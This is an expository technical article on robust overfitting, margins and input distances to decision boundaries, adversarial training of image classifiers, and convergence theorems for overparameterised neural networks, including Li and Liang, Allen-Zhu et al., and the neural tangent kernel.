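# Robust overfitting and the memorisation of training samples by neural networks

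## Decision boundaries, margins and adversarial training

Robust overfitting occurs when a neural network keeps getting harder to fool on its training samples but gets easier to fool on new ones. It appears in adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs that are each slightly altered to make it err. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the phenomenon in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on several image datasets. Ordinary training rarely fails this way, since large networks usually fit their whole training set and still classify new samples well.

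The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the network's predicted class changes. For both kinds of training, we can ask how far the fitted samples lie from this boundary. Researchers measure that distance in at least three ways, so the usual answer, "far away", can be true by one measure and false by another.

### Classifiers, losses and fitted samples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most of the evidence on this question comes from images, which are represented as lists of pixel values. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a point in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The last layer of the network returns one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each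 one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, averaged over the training samples. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, rewrite it in terms of logits. If z(y) is the logit of the correct class and the sum runs over all the wrong classes k, then

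loss = log( 1 + Σ exp( z(k) − z(y) ) ).

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps between logits. It shrinks as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, but no finite gap brings it to zero. In this literature, convergence can therefore mean either that the training loss comes close to zero or that the training error (the share of misclassified training samples) reaches zero. Zero error is a much weaker condition. With two classes, a sample whose correct class gets a probability of 0.51 already counts as fitted, although its loss is still 0.67.

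A network is overparameterised when it has many more parameters than it needs to fit its training samples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can reproduce any labelling of n samples in d dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this comes to about 103,000 parameters. The small Inception network (a convolutional image classifier) in the same paper has 1.65 million.

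The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether ordinary training finds them, the same researchers replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and kept the same training settings. The Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. Training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning.

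Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the network can only have stored them sample by sample. This experiment is the reason researchers began to speak of memorisation, which means fitting the label of a particular training sample in a way that does not carry over to new samples. It also shows that training accuracy reveals little about test accuracy, because the same network, trained on the true labels under the same settings, again fitted 100% of the training set but classified 85.75% of the test set correctly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still bases its account of the generalisation puzzle on this contrast. After this experiment, Li and Liang (2018) and Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2019) proved convergence theorems for very wide networks.

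### Three meanings of "far"

The output margin of a sample is the logit of its correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the network classifies the sample correctly and zero on the decision boundary. A low loss requires a large margin. With two classes, a loss of 0.01 means the correct class has a probability of exp(−0.01), or about 0.99, so the margin is log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. With ten classes, the same loss gives a margin between 4.6, when one other class has all the remaining probability, and 6.8, when the nine other classes share it equally.

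A logit gap of 4.6 does not by itself determine how much the image would have to change to reach the decision boundary. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by ten makes every logit ten times larger, so the gap grows from 4.6 to 46 and the loss drops to about 10⁻²⁰. The decision boundary does not move, because any two logits that were tied before are still tied.

Input distance is the size of the smallest change that brings the sample onto the boundary. It depends on how one measures size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, while the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The distance is measured in the worst direction, though most directions are harmless. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews evidence that random noise has to be very strong before a typical network changes its answer, yet a tiny,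 specially chosen change is enough for virtually any correctly classified sample. Probing the boundary with random noise would therefore overestimate input distance.

The data limit how large input distances can be, however long a classifier is trained. If it fits two samples of different classes, the straight line between them must cross the decision boundary, so at least one of them has an input distance of no more than half their separation.

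Feature distance moves the question inside the network. The layer before the logits represents each input as a list of numbers, its features, and in the space of these features the boundaries between classes are flat. For a given rival class, the distance to the tie is exactly the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weight vectors. Pictures of well-separated classes often show this space. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) takes VGG19, an image classifier with 512 features, trains it to 100% training accuracy, and plots the cats and dogs of the training set along the two main directions of variation. The blurry, ambiguous regions of earlier training stages have gone. (Two directions out of 512 are not many.)

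Descriptions of decision boundaries in feature space do not carry over to pixel space. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) moves each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the training set's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of training images. Doing this in pixel space reduces the model's accuracy from above 90% to 33%, so many of the images cross a decision boundary on the way to the hull. The same operation in feature space leaves the accuracy unchanged, so no boundary lies between the test samples and the hull there.

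Feature distance has no natural unit either. ReLU units pass positive numbers through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. In a network that uses them, multiplying the weights and biases that produce the features by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten makes every feature distance ten times larger without changing the logits.

### What a margin guarantees about the input

Output margin and input distance do have a connection, and it runs through a third quantity: how fast the margin can change as the input changes. Write g(x) for the output margin of a correctly classified sample x. Suppose that within radius R of x the margin never changes by more than L times the distance moved. The smallest such L is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. Now let x + δ be the nearest boundary point, and suppose it lies within that radius. The margin there is zero, so

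g(x) = g(x) − g(x + δ) ≤ L · ‖δ‖,

and dividing by L gives ‖δ‖ ≥ g(x)/L. If the nearest boundary point lies outside the radius, the distance is more than R anyway. Hence

input distance ≥ the smaller of g(x)/L and R.

Hein and Andriushchenko proved a slightly sharper form of the bound, with a separate constant for each rival class, and showed that it is exact for linear classifiers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extended it to ReLU networks, whose logits are not differentiable everywhere. They illustrate the bound by plotting the margin against the input and drawing two lines through the sample with slopes +L and −L. The margin must stay within the double cone between these lines, so it cannot reach zero before the falling line does, at a distance of g(x)/L from the sample.

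Experiments on CIFAR-10 commonly let each pixel value change by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a margin of 4.6 to guarantee that radius, L must not exceed about 147. In the ℓ∞ norm, L is the largest value within the radius of the sum of the margin's absolute sensitivities to all 3,072 pixel values, so the average absolute sensitivity must stay below 0.05 everywhere in that region. A network's loss does not determine whether it meets this condition. Training can also raise the margin and L by the same factor, as the tenfold scaling of the last layer does, which leaves the guaranteed radius unchanged.

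The Lipschitz constant L is hard to find in practice. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid but usually very loose upper bound, and they prefer to build networks whose constant is known in advance. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) proves that if the map from inputs to features never stretches distances, an input's Euclidean distance to the decision boundary is at least its feature distance to that boundary, which is the logit gap divided by the length of the weight difference. Ordinary networks have no such restriction, so one cannot read their feature distances as distances between images.

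### Adversarial training

The bound suggests two ways to move the boundary away from a sample: raise the margin or lower L. Adversarial training takes a more direct route and demands low loss on a whole neighbourhood of the sample. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations. For training samples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, weights θ and a fixed radius ε, the problem is

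min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ].

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each sample that most increases the loss under the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. A network that memorises a training sample under this objective fits the sample's label throughout the ball of radius ε around it, but this fit does not carry over to new samples.

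Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The common substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation inside the ball and repeats the step

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇ₓ loss( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ), −ε, ε ).

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel value by the same small amount α in that direction, then clips any value outside the permitted range back into it. After a fixed number of steps, commonly ten, the network trains on the resulting image.

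*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that keeps the ordinary loss on the unperturbed sample and adds a penalty for the largest change in the network's output that a perturbation within the radius can cause. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 increased the accuracy of a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image classifier) under attack from 26.5% to 50.6%, but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images by nearly ten percentage points.

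### Robust correctness as a distance

A sample is robustly correct at radius ε if the network labels it correctly and no perturbation of size ε or less changes that, with ties counted as errors. Equivalently, the network labels the sample correctly and the sample's input distance exceeds ε. If the distance were ε or less, the ball of radius ε around the sample would contain a tie. Conversely, if some point in the ball had the wrong label, the margin would change continuously from positive to zero or below along the straight path from the sample to that point. It would then reach zero inside the ball, so the input distance would be at most ε.

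The TRADES paper expresses the same fact in terms of error rates. It splits robust error into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of samples that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Robust error on the training set therefore measures input distance at a single threshold, ε. Zero ordinary training error guarantees only that every training sample has an input distance above zero, whereas zero robust training error would guarantee a distance above ε.

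PGD can only estimate this. When it finds a perturbation that changes the predicted label, the sample lies within ε of the boundary. When it finds none, a better attack might still succeed, so the error rate under PGD is a lower bound on the true robust error. Measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked one of their TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods at the same radius and measured 81.24% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, 61.38% under DeepFool and 56.61% under PGD with 20 steps. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only another 0.18 percentage points.

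That last figure is somewhat reassuring, as is an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They concede that isolated, much worse perturbations may still exist. Certainty would require complete verification, which either proves a sample robust or produces a counterexample. Brau and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes it infeasible for networks of practical size.

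### The inference in question

Overparameterised networks converge on their training sets, so their training samples are thought to lie far from the decision boundary. If so, the training set contains few, if any, boundary points (inputs on or very near the boundary), and anyone who needs such points would have to construct them.

If distance from the decision boundary means output margin, the inference from convergence to distance holds almost by definition for most samples, provided that convergence means low loss and not merely zero error. A sample on the boundary has a probability of at most one half for its correct class, and so a loss of at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 over 50,000 samples therefore still allows a fair number of them, about 720, to lie exactly on the boundary.

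Applying this inference to input distance requires a further premise about how steeply the margin falls around each sample, which convergence does not establish. Mickisch and colleagues describe it as a common belief that training moves a neural network's decision boundary away from the training data, but they dispute this based on their own distance measurements.

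## Li and Liang 2018 and Allen-Zhu et al. 2019: why large networks fit their training sets

For any labelling of the training set, there are weights that reproduce it, but that does not explain why training finds them. Gradient descent only follows the local slope of the loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex, so training could in principle get stuck at a bad local minimum. Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, proved that this does not happen in a wide enough network with one hidden layer. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018; often cited as 2019, when they presented it at a conference), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep networks. Anyone who argues from convergence to distance can cite these two papers for the convergence.

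### Li and Liang: one hidden layer and clustered data

Li and Liang study a network with m hidden neurons whose logit for class i is

fᵢ(x) = Σᵣ a(i,r) · ReLU( ⟨wᵣ, x⟩ ).

Here ⟨wᵣ, x⟩ is the inner product of the input x with neuron r's weight vector wᵣ. Training changes only the vectors wᵣ, whose entries start as independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/m. The output weights a(i,r) keep their random initial values. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of samples.

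The main assumption is that each of the k classes consists of l clusters, with clusters from different classes at least δ apart and no cluster more than δ/(8l) in diameter. All inputs also have length 1. If a class is the digit 1, its clusters might be different ways of writing it. The classes need not be linearly separable. In Li and Liang's example, one class has small balls around (0,0) and (2,2), and the other has small balls around (0,2) and (2,0). If the balls have diameter 0.1, the gap between the classes is 1.9, and the assumption allows diameters of up to 1.9/16, or about 0.12.

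Their Theorem 4.1 states that for every ε > 0 there is a width, polynomial in k, l, 1/δ and 1/ε, above which SGD with high probability learns a network that classifies a new sample correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. This width does not depend on the input dimension, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the width. SGD uses each training sample once here, so the theorem is about accuracy on new data from the same clusters, not the fit to a fixed training set.

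The result about fitting comes from a remark after the theorem. One can treat each of the N training samples as a separate cluster with diameter zero. The assumption then requires only some positive distance δ′ between samples, and a width polynomial in N and 1/δ′ is enough to fit arbitrary labels. If each sample has probability 1/N, an error rate below 1/N means the network classifies every sample correctly.

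Li and Liang use these two readings to explain the random-label experiments. The same very wide network can fit arbitrary labels, yet it generalises if the data fall into a few clusters. Li and Liang concede that real data may be separable in some metric other than Euclidean distance, in which case the version with a few large clusters would not apply, but the version with one cluster per sample still would.

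### Why few neurons switch

ReLU networks are hard to analyse because neurons switch on and off during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's weights has the form

Σₛ c(s,r) · 1[ ⟨wᵣ, xₛ⟩ ≥ 0 ] · xₛ.

The coefficient c(s,r) shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the right answer on sample s. The bracket equals 1 if neuron r is on for that sample and 0 if it is off. Li and Liang define a "pseudo gradient" by the same formula, except they use the initial weights in the bracket, so no neuron ever switches on or off.

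In a wide network the two gradients agree for most neurons. Each step moves a weight vector by at most about the learning rate η, so t steps move it by at most about ηt. If a neuron's inner product with every sample starts more than τ from zero, the neuron cannot switch on or off for any sample until its weights have moved by about τ. The initial inner products are normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 1/√m, so few of them start that close to zero. With ten clusters and τ = σ/1000, Li and Liang's bound implies that at most 2.7% of the neurons could switch before their weights have moved by about τ.

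Width helps because the learning rate falls as 1/m. Over a given number of steps, a weight vector moves a distance of order 1/m, while its inner products with the samples start at order 1/√m. The share of neurons that switch on or off therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The network's output still changes by a useful amount because the tiny changes across the m neurons are coordinated and add up.

The proof also has to show that the pseudo gradient stays large as long as errors remain. In a linear network, the terms from different samples might cancel, but the ReLU prevents this. The argument for a misclassified sample uses the neurons whose pre-activation is close to zero on that sample but far from zero on samples of other classes. As such a neuron's initial weights vary along the direction of the misclassified sample, that sample's term has a kink where the neuron switches on. The terms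 from other classes are linear there, so they cannot cancel the kink. Terms from the same class cannot cancel it either, because they have the same sign. A fraction of the neurons of order δ/(kl) therefore keeps a large pseudo gradient.

These two facts together produce convergence. If k, l and δ are treated as constants, each step lowers the loss by an amount of order ηmε² while an error of ε remains, so training takes about 1/(ηmε²) steps. The true gradient and the pseudo gradient stay close enough for about σε/η steps, so training finishes in time if 1/(ηmε²) < σε/η. The learning rate cancels, and with σ = 1/√m the condition becomes m ≥ 1/ε⁶, up to constants and logarithms.

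Li and Liang checked the mechanism on synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions and ten classes of two clusters each. Test accuracy quickly reached 100%, while fewer than 10% of the activation patterns changed and the weights moved by less than 10% of their initial length. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found weaker versions of the same tendencies, which became clearer in wider networks.

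### Allen-Zhu, Li and Song: deep networks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues drop the clusters altogether. They assume n training samples of length 1, any two of them at least δ apart, and a network with L hidden layers of m ReLU neurons each. Training changes the weight matrices of the hidden layers, while the input and output matrices keep their random initial values. The main theorems use squared loss,

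F = ½ Σᵢ ‖ output(xᵢ) − target(xᵢ) ‖²,

summed over the training samples. For simplicity, the formulas below are for a network with one output, and they omit constants.

Under Theorem 1, if m is at least a certain polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, gradient descent from random weights with high probability brings F below any chosen ε within

T = poly(n, L)/δ² · log(1/ε)

steps. Theorem 2 is the corresponding result for SGD. The proof of Theorem 1 uses a width of n²⁴L¹²/δ⁸, up to logarithmic factors, and n⁶L²/δ² · log(1/ε) steps.

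The number of steps depends only on the logarithm of the target ε, because the loss falls by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Optimisation theorists call this a linear rate. If the loss falls by 0.1% a step, it takes ln(10⁶)/−ln(0.999), or about 13,800 steps, to fall a million-fold, and another 13,800 to do so again.

Two further theorems make this possible, and both hold only for weights close to their initial values. Theorem 3 bounds the length of the gradient from both sides:

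F · δm/n² ≲ ‖∇F‖² ≲ F · Lnm.

The lower bound matters more because it means the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero. This neighbourhood therefore contains no local minimum or saddle point with a positive loss.

A large gradient is of little use if the slope changes abruptly within a single step, as it can at the kinks of ReLU. Theorem 4 limits the damage. For a small change W′ in the weights,

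F(W + W′) ≤ F(W) + ⟨∇F(W), W′⟩ + a · ‖W′‖ · √F(W) + b · ‖W′‖²,

where a grows as √m, up to a logarithmic factor, and b grows as m. For a smooth function the last term would be the only correction. The term with a accounts for the kinks, and it matters less and less compared with the last term as the network gets wider.

Now let W′ be one step of gradient descent, −η∇F. The inner product lowers the loss by η‖∇F‖², which by Theorem 3 is at least a fixed fraction of F. With a small learning rate and a large width, the two corrections cancel only part of this decrease, so each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − c·ηδm/n² for some constant c.

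The proof also requires the weights to stay where Theorems 3 and 4 apply. Each step's length is at most proportional to √F, so the steps shrink geometrically and their sum is finite. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the total movement by n³ log m/(δ√m). Each hidden weight matrix starts with a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about √(2m), so the movement relative to this length falls roughly as 1/m.

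Theorem 6 extends the result to other losses. For cross-entropy, gradient descent reaches 100% training accuracy in poly(n, L)/δ² steps, again given a sufficient polynomial width.

### The four steps of the proof

The proof first shows that a signal keeps a length of about 1 at every layer of the random initial network, because on average each random matrix doubles the squared length and ReLU then halves it. Two samples that start δ apart also stay at least a constant times δ apart in every layer. This is hard to prove without a factor that grows exponentially with depth, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues regard avoiding that factor as one of their main contributions.

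Next, Allen-Zhu et al. show that the network is stable. If the weight matrices move by at most a small ω, then at most about mω^(2/3)L of the m neurons in a layer switch on or off for a given sample, and the layer's outputs change by at most about ωL^(5/2). This is the deep-network counterpart of Li and Liang's argument about switching, and Allen-Zhu et al. describe it as the most technical part of their paper. The trained weights depend on the random initial weights, so the proof has to cover every set of weights near the initial ones.

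The third step bounds the gradient from below. For a single sample, the bound follows fairly easily from the first two steps. With many samples, their contributions to the gradient could again cancel. But the samples remain separated in every layer, so even if one sample's contribution is held fixed, the others keep enough randomness to prevent cancellation. Allen-Zhu and colleagues credit this idea to Li and Liang and say it is the only technical idea they borrowed.

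The last step proves Theorem 4 by tracking how a change in the weights spreads through the layers. The change in each layer's output is at most about L^1.5 times the change in the weights, so again it does not grow exponentially with depth.

### The link to the neural tangent kernel

If the weights barely move, a first-order approximation around their starting point W₀ should describe the network well. Write f(x; W) for its output and

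f(x; W₀ + W′) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ⟨ ∇f(x; W₀), W′ ⟩.

The approximation is linear in W′, although it is not linear in x. Its training depends on the data only through the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

K(x, x̃) = ⟨ ∇f(x; W₀), ∇f(x̃; W₀) ⟩,

which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in 2018 and proved that it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide. Under squared loss, with very small steps, the vector u of errors on the training samples then follows du/dt = −Ku, where K is the matrix of kernel values between samples. Every component of the error decays exponentially, and the smallest eigenvalue of K sets the slowest rate. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) summarises the kernel results in these terms.

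Theorem 5 of Allen-Zhu et al. requires only polynomial width instead of infinite width. For inputs fixed in advance, the kernel is close to its initial value whenever the weights are near theirs, and the weights that gradient descent finds also approximately solve the linearised problem.

Several groups reached similar results in the same weeks of autumn 2018. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent converges at a linear rate for two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss, provided that no two inputs are parallel. Du and other co-authors studied deep networks in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Allen-Zhu and colleagues object that this result does not cover ReLU and that its bound grows exponentially with depth for fully connected networks. Zou, Cao and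 colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, proved convergence for binary classification with a broad family of losses. All three proofs need a large but finite width, and Du's two-layer proof and Zou's rely on the weights staying near their initial values.

### The other "Allen-Zhu et al. 2019"

The citation "Allen-Zhu et al. 2019" can also refer to *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018), which appeared as a preprint in the same month. That paper covers which functions networks with two or three layers can learn from samples. If some smaller network with smooth activations achieves an average loss of OPT on the data distribution, then SGD on a sufficiently large ReLU network reaches OPT + ε on new data, and the number of samples it needs hardly depends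 on the size of the large network.

Allen-Zhu and Li's convergence theorem with Song applies to any depth and any labels, but it covers only the training loss. Their theorem with Liang covers new data, but only for shallow networks, and it is useful only when a fairly simple target function fits the data well. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang set aside the earlier fitting theorems as irrelevant to learnability because those theorems "do not cover generalization". The paper with Song is the one to cite for the claim that large networks fit their training sets.

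### What the theorems imply about distance

With squared loss, a small enough total training loss puts a lower bound on every training sample's output margin. Suppose there are two classes with targets +1 and −1, and the sign of a single output decides the class. Theorem 1 allows us to choose ε = 0.005. The total loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so the squared errors add up to at most 0.01 and no single error exceeds 0.1. Outputs are therefore between 0.9 and 1.1 for positive samples and between −1.1 and −0.9 for negative samples. If we treat the output as one class's logit and zero as the other's, every training sample has an output margin of at least 0.9.

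Because F is the total loss over the training set, a small F means that every sample has a small error. An average loss of 0.005 over 50,000 samples would allow a total of 250, and the output for a single sample could be wrong by more than 22. Making the total small instead of the average takes relatively few extra steps because the loss falls at a linear rate. At 0.1% a step, lowering it by a further factor of 50,000 takes about 10,800 steps.

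For cross-entropy, Theorem 6 guarantees only that every training sample gets the right label, which requires only an arbitrarily small positive margin. The proof gives slightly more. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that an objective error of 1/4 suffices for perfect training accuracy. A sample with a loss of at most 1/4 has a probability of at least exp(−0.25), or about 0.78, for its correct class, so its margin is at least log(0.78/0.22), or about 1.26. This lower bound is a constant, however, and is well below the margin of 4.6 at a loss of 0.01.

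Theorem 6 also has a clause for convex losses, which shows that training can make the loss arbitrarily low. Its proof assumes that some finite output minimises the loss, so it does not cover cross-entropy, which is convex in the logits but has no finite minimiser. The clause therefore does not establish that margins under cross-entropy keep growing after the network classifies every training sample correctly.

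Neither result gives a lower bound on the distance from a training sample to the nearest input where the network's output changes sign, because each theorem's conclusion covers only the network's values at n points. A function that equals 0.95 at a sample and falls below zero 0.001 units away satisfies the conclusion of Theorem 1, as does one that stays positive much farther from the sample.

The separation δ in the assumptions is a distance between samples, not a guaranteed distance from each sample to the decision boundary. Theorem 1 holds for every labelling, including those in which the two closest samples have opposite labels and the decision boundary has to pass between them. A guarantee that covers every sample and every labelling therefore cannot exceed half the smallest distance between samples.

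One might try to get an input distance from the Lipschitz bound, by dividing the margin by the largest slope around the sample. The proof does limit how strongly the output can respond to changes in a hidden layer, but the limit grows as √m. Even if it held throughout a neighbourhood of each sample, it would guarantee only a radius of order 1/√m, which shrinks as the network gets wide enough for the theorem to apply. (The true slope with respect to the input may well be much smaller.)

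The samples are relatively closer to the boundary in feature space. In the setting of Theorem 1 with one output, the last layer's weight vector has m independent standard normal entries that are not trained, so its length is about √m. A sample with an output between 0.9 and 1.1 therefore has a last-layer representation about 1/√m from the boundary, although the representation itself has a length of about 1. At a width of 10,000, that distance is about 0.01. The untrained network's outputs are also of order 1, so training mostly moves samples to the correct side of the boundary without moving them appreciably further from it.

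### Unrealistic widths and motionless weights

No real network is wide enough to satisfy the assumptions. The required number of neurons in each layer includes a factor of n²⁴, which is about 6 × 10¹¹² for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The small Inception network that fitted random labels on the same images has 1.65 million parameters in total. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du and co-authors acknowledge this gap in their own bounds, noting that in realistic networks the number of parameters, not the width, is a large constant multiple of n.

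Allen-Zhu and colleagues accept that their polynomials are too large for practical use. They reply that most of the factors come from a worst-case treatment of ReLU's kinks, that the polynomials would be much smaller for smooth activations, and that they did not try to tighten the exponents. This is a fair answer to the complaint about an exponent of 24, but it does not address the other half of the objection, which is that the proof keeps the weights close to their initial values.

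Allen-Zhu et al. have two replies to that objection. First, the permitted movement is larger than it looks, because individual weights start at a size of only about 1/√m, and a small coordinated change can alter the outputs completely. Second, they acknowledge that real training often leaves the permitted region, so they trained VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss around the current weights at six points between epoch 5 and epoch 160. Each time the gradient was still large, and following it still lowered the loss. Six two-dimensional plots are weak evidence about a space with millions of dimensions, but they suggest that descent keeps working where the proof no longer applies.

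These results do not show that a practical network behaves like its kernel, and the difference in accuracy indicates that it does not. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang cite a test accuracy of 96% on CIFAR-10 for ResNet (an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers), against 77% for the NTK of an infinitely wide network. The usual explanation is that a practical network learns features, changing its internal representations during training, while the kernel fixes them at the start. So even if someone worked out where the NTK's decision boundary lies, the result might not apply to practical networks.

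Later work has considerably reduced the required widths. Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021) compare the earlier bounds with their own in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*. The proof in Nguyen (2021), *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, requires only one wide layer. The last column of the table gives only the factor that depends on the number of samples, n, calculated for n = 50,000.

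| Result | Required width | Factor in n |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | n²⁶L³⁸, every hidden layer | 1.5 × 10¹²² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | n²⁴L¹², every hidden layer | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu (2019) | n⁸L¹², every hidden layer | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| Noy and colleagues | n²L, every hidden layer | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Nguyen | n, n² or n³, one layer, depending on the initialisation | 5 × 10⁴ to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

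Nguyen's result is the more direct of the two from 2021. It covers squared loss and ordinary gradient descent on all layers, and the proof only has to track the output of the last hidden layer. In the most favourable case, the result requires a layer with on the order of 50,000 neurons for 50,000 samples, which is still wide but no longer unrealistic.

Noy and colleagues prove their width bound for a procedure that differs from ordinary ReLU training. They train a surrogate network in which a separate set of fixed random weights determines which neurons are on for each input, then convert it into an ordinary ReLU network with the same outputs on the training set. This shows that a ReLU network of that width can fit the data and that their procedure finds one. The two networks have the same training loss, but the conversion doesn't guarantee that their outputs match on other inputs, so their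 decision boundaries may lie at different distances from the training samples.

### Convergence outside the kernel regime

Reducing the width that the proofs require does not by itself bring feature learning into the theory. Mean-field theory, an older approach, does allow features to change. It treats neurons as particles and tracks how their distribution changes. However, *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* (2025) points out that most mean-field convergence results cover only two or three layers. That paper proves convergence to a global minimum for any number of hidden layers without relying on the kernel, but it replaces the usual training method, which moves all weights together along the gradient, with block coordinate descent, which updates one group of variables at a time.

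Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, also studies gradient descent but covers much more realistic architectures, including transformers with many layers. Training converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, for almost all initial weights and with learning rates of ordinary size. The suitable learning rate depends on the network's depth and its narrow parts, not on its largest width. Another theorem shows that every stationary point is a global minimum, except within a set of weights with measure zero. The theory requires analytic activations such as tanh or GELU, so it does not cover the ReLU networks of the 2018 papers.

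If results like Wang's hold up, the convergence half of the argument will no longer depend on unrealistically large widths or on weights that barely move. The step from convergence to input distance would still be open, because a global minimum of the training loss determines the network's outputs only at the training samples.

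## What happens to margins after every training sample is fitted

For cross-entropy loss, the convergence theorems of Li and Liang and of Allen-Zhu and colleagues cover training only until the network classifies every training sample correctly. Training usually continues past that point to lower the loss. The distance between the fitted samples and the decision boundary may then keep growing, or may only appear to grow.

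The smallest possible example has two training samples on a line, one at x = +1 with a positive label and one at x = −1 with a negative label. The classifier is f(x) = wx, and its sign decides the class. Both samples have an output margin of w, so the average logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is log(1 + e^(−w)). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weight follows

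dw/dt = 1/(1 + e^w).

Starting from w = 0, the solution satisfies w + e^w = t + 1, so w is about ln t once t is large. The output margin grows from 6.9 at t = 1,000 to 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, while the loss falls from about a thousandth to about a millionth. But wx changes sign at x = 0 for every positive w, so both samples stay at an input distance of exactly 1 from the boundary.

### Linear classifiers and the maximum margin

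In more than one dimension, the boundary can also turn as the weights grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where it ends up for linear classifiers f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, provided that some w classifies every training sample correctly. With a small enough fixed learning rate, gradient descent on the logistic loss gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

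Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training sample an output margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The length of w therefore grows like log t, while its direction approaches that of ŵ, the maximum-margin separator.

For a linear classifier, a sample's input distance is its output margin divided by the length of w. The direction of ŵ therefore maximises the smallest input distance in the training set, although the loss has no explicit term for this. Researchers call a preference that comes from the training method rather than the objective an implicit bias.

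The bias arises because a sample's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. If two samples have margins of 10 and 12, the first has e² (about 7.4) times as much influence as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 20 and 24 and the ratio is e⁴ (about 55). In the limit, only the samples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, determine the direction of the weights.

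Four points from an illustration by Soudry and colleagues show the effect on distances. The positive samples are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the negative samples are their mirror images through the origin. The vertical axis separates the classes and is 0.5 from two of the samples and 1.5 from the other two. The maximum-margin boundary is a diagonal that is √2, or about 1.41, from all four. Moving the boundary from the vertical axis to this diagonal makes the two nearest samples almost three times as far from it and the other two slightly closer.

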